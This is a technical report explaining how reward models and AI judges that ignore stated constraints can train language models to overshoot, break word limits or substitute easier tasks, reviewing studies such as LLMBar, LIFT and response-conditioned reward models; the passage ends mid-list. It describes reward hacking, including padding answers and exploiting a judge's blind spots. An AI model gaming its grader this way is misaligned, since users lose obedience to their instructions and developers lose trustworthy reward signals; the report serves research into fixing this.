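# How reward models that overlook instructions teach language models to overshoot or ignore constraints

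## How training on a reward can weaken obedience to instructions

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a large body of text and then on a smaller set of example conversations. After this, it can answer questions and carry out tasks. In a later stage, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this stage to make models more helpful, better at mathematics and programming, and better at doing what users ask.

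Training on a reward can make a model worse at following instructions while its average score rises. This can happen when the score rises with length, polish or a correct result but hardly changes when an answer breaks the user's conditions, such as "in under 50 words" or "change only this file". It is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its measured reward without improving what the designers wanted to measure, or even while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys reward hacking more broadly, including flattery of the user, invented justifications and answers padded to raise the grader's score.

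### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a word from reinforcement learning. In the classic arrangement its scores come, at one remove, from people. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a *preference pair*: one chosen answer and one rejected answer. Nobody can hire enough annotators to grade every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the annotators' choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). The usual recipe turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability that an annotator would pick the first answer:

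P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

That formula depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can learn about word limits only from pairs in which one answer stays within the limit and the other exceeds it. The score can also reflect any feature that predicts the annotators' choices, including features they would reject if asked.

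An *AI judge* is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers in place of a trained reward model. This is cheaper than collecting human labels, and developers can write their criteria directly into the prompt. A *verifier* is a simpler program that checks one constraint, such as a word count, and returns pass or fail. Similar programs compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on code.

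Given a source of scores, the standard objective, as Wang and colleagues write it, is to maximise the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their distributions over answers differ. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. When β is small, the reward outweighs the penalty.

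One widely used method for pursuing such an objective is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes several answers. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a group has two long answers and two short ones that differ only in length, and the long ones score slightly higher. After the division, the long answers get +1 and the short ones −1, whether the original gap was a full point or a tenth of one. A slight bias in the scores can therefore have quite a strong effect on the policy, although real groups differ in many other ways at once, which dilutes the effect.

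*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on preference pairs. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. The same σ formula applies, with β·log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. A preference for obedience could then come only from the pairs. If the chosen answers break their limits more often than the rejected ones do, DPO can teach the model to break limits even without a faulty reward model.

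The crudest method is *best-of-n selection*, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Doing this at the time of use doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can also train the model on the winning answers, and it then learns whatever traits earned high scores.

### An answer that looks better than it is

The instruction "Explain how vaccines work in no more than 50 words, without medical jargon" has two parts. The *request* is the task, which is to explain how vaccines work. The *constraints* are the conditions the answer must meet, here the 50-word limit and the ban on medical jargon. Other constraints concern format, content, or scope (which files to edit, which paragraphs to leave alone). *Adherence* means doing the requested task within all the stated constraints, so a 60-word answer fails even if it is otherwise excellent.

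An *off-instruction answer* looks good but departs from what the user asked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a collection of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. One instruction asks for "apple, banana, orange, grape" in alphabetical order. The good answer contains only "apple, banana, grape, orange". The bad one opens with "No problem! Here's the sorted list." and then puts grape first. A grader that responds to tone may prefer the bad answer, even though checking the order would show that it is wrong.

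The researchers took 100 of the pairs from existing preference data, discarding or rewriting any whose label was a matter of taste. They built the other 319 to mislead. For the largest group, of 134, they took an instruction, searched the same dataset for a similar but different one, and had a weak model answer the original while a stronger source answered the similar one. In one pair, the instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side 4. The correct answer is "96", and the misleading one is a fluent, lengthy explanation of how to calculate the surface area of any cube, which would be a good answer to a different instruction. For other pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or directly wrote a plausible but unhelpful answer. The researchers wrote 46 pairs by hand.

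The researchers then filtered the candidates using four judges built on ChatGPT. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts who had not written the pairs agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial ones, so there is little doubt about the right answers.

GPT-4, with a plain prompt, chose correctly on 73.1% of the adversarial pairs, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT managed 32.0%, but the filter had kept exactly the pairs that fooled it, so that figure is not very informative. The results for dedicated scorers are more informative because the filter did not target them. Two reward models from a project called AlpacaFarm reached 31.1% and 38.0%, and a separate preference model reached 31.1%, all worse than guessing.

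When Zeng and colleagues added a few rules to the judge's prompt, including one that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 80.8%. Their best combination of prompts raised it to 82.8%. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not help. With the rules in place, it lowered accuracy to 76.6%, and the written reasoning was often more biased towards the more polished answer.

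### Judges since then

Those scores are from 2023 and no longer describe the strongest models. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *IF-RewardBench* that LLMBar is close to saturation. It is still hard for smaller judges, which are the practical choice when a training run has to call a judge millions of times. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which scored between 55% and 70% on the adversarial pairs. Their own training method produced the highest score.

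Wen and colleagues built a harder test, in which a judge ranks several answers to each of 842 instructions. Each instruction has about five constraints, and people checked every answer against each constraint, except where a dataset supplied scripts to do so. The judge's ranking is scored by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when it matches the true ranking and 0 when the two are unrelated. With a checklist of the constraints in its prompt, the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 0.609, while people doing the same task reached 0.755. Without the checklist, the best general model reached 0.513. The best dedicated reward model, which scores an answer as a whole and cannot use a checklist, reached 0.133.

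That last number deserves more weight than the LLMBar scores. On LLMBar, a scorer can go wrong because the bad answer is more attractive. In this benchmark, all the answers to an instruction came from one model, and the annotators removed pairs whose answers differed widely in style or writing quality. The dedicated reward models still barely track adherence, even though the answers are roughly equally attractive.

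In contrast, *SEQUOR* (2026) tested four judges on one constraint at a time and found that they detected violations more easily than they confirmed adherence. The violating answers came from models explicitly told to break the constraint, so many were probably blatant. The two findings can both be true if judges are good at catching an obvious violation of a single constraint but poor at ranking answers that each miss one constraint out of five.

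### A reward in two parts

It helps to split the score. Write

r(x, y) = q(y) + a·A(x, y)

where q(y) is the quality visible without reading the prompt (fluency, tone, layout, apparent thoroughness), A(x, y) is adherence, 1 if the answer keeps to the instruction and 0 if not, and a is the weight that the reward puts on adherence. The notation is this report's own. It is also a simplification: relevance to the topic, for instance, depends on the prompt without being quite the same thing as adherence, and so does the correctness of a mathematical answer. In such cases q stands for everything in the score apart from adherence.

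An off-instruction answer beats an obedient one if its advantage in q is larger than a. A reward can therefore include a real preference for obedience and still give the off-instruction answer a higher score. An *adherence-blind reward* is one where breaking the instructions changes the score little or not at all.

Researchers can also roughly estimate the two parts separately by scoring an answer under its own prompt and again under prompts it wasn't written for. The part of the score that remains under the other prompts behaves like q. *Poolwise* (2026) describes such comparisons using unrelated prompts, closely similar prompts and prompts of matched length, and calls the drop in score under an unrelated prompt a mismatch penalty. A large mismatch penalty would not prove that a is large, since an answer about vaccines may lose points under a prompt about tax law simply for being off topic,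 so the similar prompts are a more demanding test.

Obedience can go missing from a reward in several ways, and they predict different damage.

**A preference for surface features.** Here q includes a bonus for length, formatting or an engaging manner, and that bonus is larger than a. Much of this preference comes from the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier figures showing that the longer answer is the chosen one 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models turn that mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. The paper's own 9-billion-parameter reward model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when style favoured it and 42.4% when style favoured the wrong one. Training on such scores pushes a policy towards whatever earns the bonus, which conflicts directly with a limit on length or format.

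**Omission of adherence** occurs when a is zero because the reward measures something else, such as whether the final number in a solution is right, and has no term for brevity, format or scope. An answer that solves the problem but ignores four formatting requests gets full marks. Omission alone gives the policy no reason to break constraints, but adherence suffers if breaking them makes the rewarded result easier to reach, or if the habit of keeping them decays while the policy trains on other things.

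A reward may check only some of the constraints a model is given. For example, a developer may write verifiers for word counts and keywords but none for tone. Or the judge's prompt may include the user's message but leave out the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company deploying the model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt. When the reward misses some constraints, average adherence can rise during training while adherence to those constraints gets worse, so a single overall figure may hide the problem.

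A judge can also miss part of an instruction even when the full instruction is in its prompt. Gemini-3-Flash, the best judge Wen and colleagues tested without checklists, scored 0.589 on single-turn instructions, 0.489 when some constraints were in a system prompt, and 0.460 when constraints were spread over a conversation. With checklists, judges were generally better at constraints on numbers and format than at those on style or on fitting a described situation. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which also tests judges constraint by constraint, found that overall scores can hide large differences between constraints. In the notation above, a is better thought of as a list of weights than as a single weight, and some of them may be near zero.

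Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how a model responds to feedback from a judge that isn't given the constraints. The model answered prompts with checkable constraints, the judge commented, the model revised its answer, and a program counted how many constraints the revision met. In the main test, the judge's prompt left out the whole task. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round of comments lowered it further. The model met 87% when told only to revise, and 90% when given an accurate list of the constraints it had failed. In an exploratory variant, the judge saw the request without the constraints, and its comments did nearly as much harm. The study is a preprint from one company and involved no training, but it shows that feedback from a judge that hasn't seen the constraints can leave a model less obedient than no feedback would.

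### A 50-word limit, worked through

How far can training shift a policy's behaviour? For the objective above, reward minus a charge for drift, the best possible policy has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the right-hand side π* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So the ideal trained policy is the starting policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its score. (Actual training runs stop short of this optimum and make errors on the way. The formula gives the direction of the pull, and its rough strength, better than it gives a forecast.)

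Take the vaccine prompt with its 50-word limit, and suppose that the starting model runs over the limit in 40% of its answers. Suppose too that every over-long answer scores exactly 1.0 higher than every short one, because it looks more thorough, and that the reward puts no weight on the limit. Set β = 0.5. Each over-long answer then gains a factor of exp(1.0/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39 relative to the short ones. The over-long share becomes

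0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6) ≈ 0.83

The model now breaks the limit 83% of the time, even though its average reward has gone up.

If the reward also subtracts 1.5 for breaking the limit (a = 1.5 in the notation above), an over-long answer scores 0.5 less than one within the limit. Its factor is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and its share drops to 0.147 / 0.747, or about 20%. A penalty of exactly 1.0 would cancel the premium and leave the share at its original 40%. Any smaller penalty still makes the model less obedient than it was before training. A developer who adds weight for following instructions therefore can't tell whether it is enough without knowing the size of the premium.

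Real judges miss some violations. Suppose a judge applies the 1.5 penalty to only half of the over-long answers. If the misses are random, so that each over-long answer has an even chance of escaping, the average penalty is 0.75 and the share of over-long answers settles at about 52%. Random misses mostly just weaken the penalty's effect. If the judge instead always misses one recognisable half, say the answers that run to 60 words rather than 200, the policy learns to produce that kind. The share is then about 72%, and about 95% of the remaining violations are of the kind the judge misses.

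Best-of-n selection does not use β. Without the penalty, the highest-scoring of four samples is over-long unless all four are short, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. So the system returns an over-long answer about 87% of the time, slightly more often than the fully trained policy. Selection depends only on which score is highest, so a premium of 0.01 would produce the same 87% as a premium of 1.0. With the penalty, the selected sample breaks the limit only when all four do, which happens less than 3% of the time.

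The example depends on the link between length and score. If over-long answers scored no better than short ones, the share would stay at 40% even if the reward ignored the limit completely. A reward that ignores a constraint does harm when the qualities it favors tend to occur together with what the user forbade. This is obviously the case for word limits, but much less clearly so for a request to avoid the letter "e".

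### What would count as proof

This process could produce three behaviours. *Overshoot* is producing or doing more than the user requested, as when a model answers a yes-or-no question with an essay, or a coding agent fixes a bug and also reorganises the surrounding files. *Ignored limits* are breaches of a stated length, format or other condition. *Task substitution* is doing an easier or different task instead of the one requested, as in the general lecture on cubes. These behaviours overlap, since an answer that overshoots a word limit has also ignored it, but they need different measurements. A word counter can detect a breach of length but can't detect that a well-formatted answer addresses the wrong question.

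The arithmetic shows that a reward could cause these behaviours, but not that one did. Similarly, a judge's errors on LLMBar indicate what a policy might learn from that judge, but the benchmark doesn't involve training a policy.

Observing a finished model's behaviour reveals almost nothing about its cause. If a released model writes 300 words when asked for 100, the reward may be responsible, but the example conversations from the earlier training stage may also have been long, the model may be bad at counting words, or a system prompt may ask for thoroughness. Comparing the model before and after reward training can link the behaviour to that stage but can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the stage also changed the prompts the model practised on and the number of updates it went through.

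Researchers can settle whether a reward weakens adherence to instructions by varying the reward in an experiment. They train two copies of one model on the same prompts for the same amount of time, with rewards that ideally differ only in how much adherence counts. They then measure adherence on new instructions, using something other than the training reward, because a policy trained to score well with a judge can do so even if it follows instructions poorly. Verifiers work well for this, and the benchmarks IFEval and IFBench consist of prompts whose constraints a program can check. Because they cover only such constraints, detecting task substitution usually requires human readers, or a judge that has the full instruction and has itself been tested in a way like those described above.

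## Word limits and the preference for longer answers

Length is convenient for testing whether preference data can lead, through the reward model and the policy, to broken constraints. A program can measure length exactly, and a word limit is one of the simplest constraints a user can state. There is strong evidence that reward models come to favour long answers and that policies learn to write them, but the evidence that this leads policies to break stated limits is considerably weaker.

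### How a preference for length reaches the policy

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the early part of this process using models with 7 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and synthetic preferences over conversational replies (RLCD). They then trained a policy against each reward model with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that also penalizes drift from the starting model.

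Within a batch of answers, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The policies' answers grew longer accordingly, from an average of 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To check whether longer answers scored higher simply because they were better, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. A policy that had learned to write better answers at any given length would show gains within the bins. These gains made up 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

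Then they threw the reward model away and paid for length alone. The new reward was

1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

which peaks when an answer reaches a target length L, for example 156 tokens on WebGPT. Simulated annotators, a set of OpenAI models standing in for human raters, preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained on real reward models managed 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure a reward that knows nothing about content reproduced nearly all of the improvement.

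The simulated annotators may also prefer longer answers, which would raise the win rates of both kinds of policy, but length alone can't explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained for length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model explains the difference. Repetition is the easiest way to pad an answer, but it strays far from what the starting model would write, so the penalty may push the policy to add description instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

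They also tried to stop the growth by raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model, rescaling the reward, dropping long answers from training and penalising length directly. Some of these runs failed to improve the reward, and the rest still produced longer answers than the starting model did. Changing the preference data had a bigger effect. When they balanced the WebGPT pairs so that the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the correlation between length and score dropped to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, so it seems to have relied mostly on length.

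Reward models built on more recent base models behaved similarly. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained several on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with the human ranking 88% of the time when the better answer was at least 100 words longer than the other, and 18% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter. The researchers then replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt". Overall accuracy hardly changed (57.9% before, 58.2% after), and the model picked the same answer in 89% of pairs. Most of its preference therefore came from q(y), the part of a score that doesn't depend on the prompt.

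Cai and colleagues also gave their reward models pairs of answers with the same meaning, only one of which met a length limit stated in the prompt. The six models scored the compliant answer higher 49% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so their rewards did not reflect whether an answer met the limit.

### Released models with a limit in the prompt

Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, measured how finished models responded to word limits in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. They started with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests. To the 802 that didn't already mention a length, they added an opening sentence asking for an answer in N words or less. For each request, N was the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave without a limit. A program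 counted the words, and even one word over the limit was a violation.

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the word limit in 49.3% of its answers and Claude 3 Opus in 37.0%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a far smaller and weaker model, exceeded it in 7.0%.

The paper also has figures for the same models answering the plain requests, which show how often they would have exceeded the limit without hearing of it. (The paper doesn't define that column. But for the three models that set the limits, the shares of answers within the limit add up to 101%, which is about right if one of the three sets each limit and a few tie.)

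| Model | Over the limit, not told of it | Over the limit, told of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 84.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% |

With no word limit, Llama 3 8B wrote the longest answers of the four models, averaging 303 words, yet it kept to limits best. If a preference for length made models break limits, it should have kept to them worst. The comparison can't settle the question because it covers only four models, whose training data is largely unpublished, but the length of a model's answers without a limit is evidently a poor guide to whether it will obey one.

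### Making the over-long winner lose

Yuan and colleagues suspected that length limits were rare in preference data. Their remedy, *length-instruction fine-tuning* (LIFT), creates pairs in which the limit matters. It starts from ordinary pairs, drops any whose two answers differ in length by less than 10 words, and makes two new copies of each remaining pair.

Suppose the chosen answer has 180 words and the rejected one has 90. The first copy sets a limit of 190 words. Both answers comply, so the 180-word answer stays the chosen one. The limit in the second copy is drawn at random between the two lengths, say 130 words. The 180-word answer is now too long, so the 90-word answer becomes the chosen one. If the chosen answer was already the shorter one, both copies keep the original order.

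The source was 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs, of which 2,977 remained after the 10-word filter. The chosen answer was the longer one in 1,894 of those (64%), so under the stated rule all 1,894 should be flipped. The paper reports 1,083 flipped pairs, but in its own breakdown that is the number of pairs whose chosen answer was already shorter. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the results.

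The useful comparison starts from one model, the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had learned only to predict text. The researchers first trained it on the chosen answers as examples. They then trained it further in one of three ways: standard DPO on the original pairs, length-regularized DPO, which penalizes long answers, or DPO on the original pairs plus the LIFT copies.

| Second stage of training | Over the limit, not told | Over the limit, told | Average words, not told | Average words, told |
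|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.7% | 65.8% | 211 | 216 |
| Length-regularized DPO, weak penalty | 57.9% | 63.8% | 204 | 217 |
| Length-regularized DPO, strong penalty | 48.6% | 45.0% | 187 | 178 |
| DPO with LIFT pairs | 65.7% | 7.1% | 220 | 151 |

The standard model writes about as much with a word limit as without one. The strong length penalty makes every answer somewhat shorter, so more of them happen to fit, but stating the limit in the prompt changes that model's behaviour only slightly. The LIFT model writes the longest answers when there is no limit and cuts them by about a third when the prompt sets one.

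The gap widens as limits tighten. When the researchers multiplied every limit by factors as low as 0.1, the standard model's violation rate climbed to almost 100%, and the length-regularized model's rose similarly. The LIFT model's rate stayed below 10%, even though nearly all the limits at the low end of that range were under 50 words, which were rare in its training data.

LIFT also tripled the win rate against a set of reference answers, from 4.6% to 13.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from losing fewer comparisons by default, because the scoring counts any over-long answer as a loss. Among answers within the limit, the win rate was about 13% for standard DPO and 15% for LIFT. Following the limits therefore doesn't seem to have reduced quality much, although this is only a rough check because the two models complied on different sets of requests.

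### Did preference training cause the violations?

The untuned base models Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B exceeded the limits 62.6% and 71.6% of the time, more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. Their answers averaged 582 and 1,935 words, so in many cases the models probably just kept writing. This failure therefore already exists before preference training.

After training on the example answers and then standard DPO, the violation rate was 65.8% for the Llama 2 model and 58.1% for the Llama 3 model, up slightly in one case and down in the other. Yuan and colleagues give no rate between the two stages, so it is unknown how much DPO alone contributed to these changes.

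Models that Meta had already tuned as assistants provide a better test, because they already followed instructions to some degree and further training could weaken that. The researchers gave these models another round of standard DPO on the same pairs, nearly two-thirds of which favoured the longer answer. Neither model seems to have become worse at following word limits. Llama 2 70B Chat's violation rate fell from 28.2% to 15.1%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's went from 7.0% to 7.1%.

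One reason may be that the training pairs favoured the longer of two fairly short answers. When given no word limit, Llama 2 Chat's answers shrank from 296 words to 218 after this training, and shorter answers fit within more limits. The training was also mild. It used a few thousand fixed pairs, whereas a commercial developer may train a policy against a reward model over many rounds of newly generated answers. Singhal's PPO runs, which used that method, more than doubled answer length on WebGPT, but they did not include a test of stated limits.

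Cai and colleagues came close to changing only the reward when they trained the same small policy with PPO against different reward models. The policy averaged 671 words per answer with the ordinary, length-biased reward model and 308 with the one described below. This is good evidence that the reward determined the length. But for these policies the researchers report only length and quality on requests without a length limit, and the Llama 3 figures above show that length on such requests is a poor guide to whether a model obeys a limit.

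The LIFT comparison also leaves the effect of the reward uncertain, because its two arms differ in their prompts and amount of data as well as in what the pairs reward. The standard arm never saw a limit during this stage. A stricter control would use the same prompts with limits but keep the original, over-long winners. If violations then rose above the standard model's, the reward would be pushing the policy over the limit. For now, the studies support only the weaker claim that models don't learn about limits from ordinary preference data but learn quickly from pairs in which the limit decides the winner.

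### Comparing one answer under two prompts

Training a reward model to account for length limits is easy. Cai and colleagues added minimum lengths ("or more") to LIFT to create LIFT-plus. Reward models trained on variants of LIFT-plus reached 85% to 95% accuracy on the test with stated limits, even with a variant that replaced the actual requests with a placeholder. But as training continued and accuracy on limits rose sharply, accuracy at recognising the better answer rose only a little and then fell back.

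Cai and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR conference in 2026, attribute the problem to the form of the comparison. A standard preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt, so the answers differ in quality and length as well as adherence. Their alternative compares the same answer under two different prompts. They call it the *response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model*, after the statisticians behind the σ formula for preference pairs.

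The extra training data come from ordinary pairs in two ways:

1. Take a chosen answer y_w with its prompt x. Add a limit that the answer breaks, which gives a new prompt x₁. The answer should score higher under x than under x₁. A 120-word explanation of vaccines, for instance, deserves a lower score when the user asked for 80 words or less.
2. Take a rejected answer y_l with the same prompt x. Add a limit that the answer meets, which gives x₂. The answer should score higher under x₂ than under x.

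The training loss applies the usual formula to both comparisons, with λ setting their relative weight:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w)) − λ · log σ(r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l))

Splitting the score into q and a·A, as before, helps explain why this might work. The first comparison has the same answer on both sides, so q(y_w) cancels, along with any bonus for length. The difference in score is then a·(1 − 0) = a, the weight on adherence. The reward model can't lower its loss on this comparison by rewarding padding or polish, only by taking the word limit into account.

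The second comparison is odder, because the answer breaks no limit under either prompt, so in that notation the two scores should be equal. It is included to stop a reward model from satisfying every comparison of the first kind by marking answers down whenever the prompt mentions any limit. Cai and colleagues saw this happen when they left it out. With only one of the two kinds of comparison, accuracy on limits fell to between 33% and 46%, worse than guessing.

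Training still includes the original pairs, which carry a preference for length, and the new comparisons don't directly remove it. The researchers hypothesize that a model that handles length as an explicit requirement relies on it less as a hidden cue. Their results fit this hypothesis but don't show that it is the mechanism.

To measure length bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would therefore score 50%. Twenty volunteers judged samples of these pairs and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. Using two small models, the researchers ran both this quality test and the test with stated limits on all four kinds of reward model. ODIN, the second in the table, is designed to reduce length bias through a training objective that separates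 length from quality.

| Reward model | Quality test (base / instruct) | Stated limits (base / instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0% / 58.0% | 51.3% / 53.5% |
| ODIN | 61.5% / 70.5% | 55.5% / 50.0% |
| LIFT-plus | 60.3% / 68.9% | 87.8% / 67.6% |
| Response-conditioned | 68.0% / 72.1% | 85.9% / 80.1% |

Both models here are versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the instruct version, ODIN removed much of the length bias and nearly matched the response-conditioned model on quality, but it still performed at chance on word limits. Removing a bonus for long answers changes q but not a. The response-conditioned method gave similar results on six other models, scoring 70% to 73% on quality and 85% to 93% on word limits.

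### From the reward model to the policy

The response-conditioned comparison also works inside DPO. DPO needs the probability of whatever it compares, which here is the probability of a prompt x given an answer y, and language models don't normally compute that. Bayes' theorem gives π(x | y) = π(x, y) / π(y). Both sides of the comparison share an answer, so π(y) cancels and only the joint probability of prompt and answer remains. As a side effect, training can also lower the loss by changing the probability the policy assigns to the prompt's wording, which doesn't improve adherence.

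In practice the policies learned to obey the length limits. The figures below are for models trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested on AlpacaEval requests that set a maximum length, which averaged 180 words.

| Training | Within the limit | Average words | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 13.6% | 424 | 35.4% |
| Length-regularized DPO | 27.7% | 519 | 47.9% |
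| LIFT-plus | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Response-conditioned DPO | 94.5% | 119 | 65.0% |

The LIFT-plus model kept to nearly every limit by writing about seven words. In the training pairs, whenever an "or less" limit falls between the lengths of the two answers, the shorter one wins. A policy can therefore learn to treat "or less" as "as short as possible" and ignore the number. (Rewards from verifiers can also produce answers that are too short, as a later section discusses.) Answers in the original LIFT experiments averaged 151 words under almost the same limits, so the collapse to seven words may be due as much to this training setup as to the method.

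There are other reasons for caution. The win rates come from GPT-4o, which was prompted to value concise answers. This would help the response-conditioned model against standard DPO, but not against LIFT-plus, whose answers were even shorter. Length-regularized DPO also strangely made the base models' free answers longer than standard DPO did. Yuan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had to reverse the sign of the length penalty as originally published. A similar sign error would explain the longer answers, but this is a guess.

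Models that already had assistant training again behaved differently. After standard DPO, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B kept to 87.7% of the limits. Length regularization barely changed that (87.0%), and both methods that included limits in the training data raised it to 100%.

### Newer models

By 2025 many models kept to a maximum length fairly well. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, phrased as a maximum, a minimum or an exact target. On maximums, 19 models scored above 90 out of 100. On exact targets, 23 scored below 60, and the highest score was 75.4, from OpenAI's o3-mini.

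These scores are more lenient than a strict count of violations would be. The average for maximums includes limits of several thousand words, which many answers would meet anyway. For exact targets, the formula penalizes shortfall more than excess, so an answer 20% too long scores 67 and one 20% too short scores 37. The researchers chose this because a user can delete extra text.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to report how many words they had written, and the models often got it wrong. Some exceeded short limits while underestimating the length of their answers. Poor counting, rather than the reward, could therefore explain missed targets. This explanation is less convincing for maximums, since a model that can't count can still aim for a shorter answer.

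The strongest current models differ widely in how well they keep to a word limit. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested twenty models by having them read a packet of documents about an invented military crisis and write a planning brief. The prompt told them to stay within 3,000 words, and a program cut off anything beyond that before grading. Across the twenty models, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) were too long, though seven models never exceeded the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash went over in all 30 of its briefs, with an average of 5,239 words. Claude Opus 5 went over in 27 of 30, averaging 3,654 words. GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limit in all 50 of its briefs.

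Compliance could differ sharply between models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never went over the limit. The obedient models could still write at length when no limit was set. GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words without a limit and 2,333 with one, and the longest of the limited briefs was 2,504 words, well under the maximum.

This was one kind of task with one limit, and it doesn't identify a cause in training. The prompt also asked for twelve steps of analysis, which encourages a longer answer. Extra demands can also reduce adherence by themselves. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints checked by a program. The average chance of meeting any given constraint started at about 72% and fell by about 8% of its current value with each one added. Adherence fell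 about twice as much for constraints on the structure of a whole text as for constraints on particular words.

MA-Bench shows how a grader can reward length even when no one intends it to. An AI judge checks each brief against a list of points written by planning experts and gives no credit for style, but a longer brief has room for more of the points. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues lifted the word limit, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 from 0.485, and the rank correlation between a model's average length and its score rose from 0.26 to 0.70. In the benchmark itself, a program enforces the limit, so words beyond it don't raise the score. A developer who used the same list as a training reward without enforcing the limit would reward models for ignoring it.

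## The same model trained on different kinds of feedback

None of the experiments on word limits varied only the reward and then tested the resulting policies on stated limits. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer. The researchers trained copies of one model on the same pool of prompts, varied the scorer that picked the winning answers, and then measured both the general appeal of the answers and how well they followed constraints.

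The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model that already followed instructions fairly well. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each prompt the model wrote two answers, a scorer graded both, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer in a preference pair for DPO. The researchers compared five scorers:

- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (Skywork for short), a reward model that ranked fourth in July 2025 on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models.
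- ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a smaller reward model that ranked 24th.
- An AI judge that rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and averaged the four. This recipe is called UltraFeedback.
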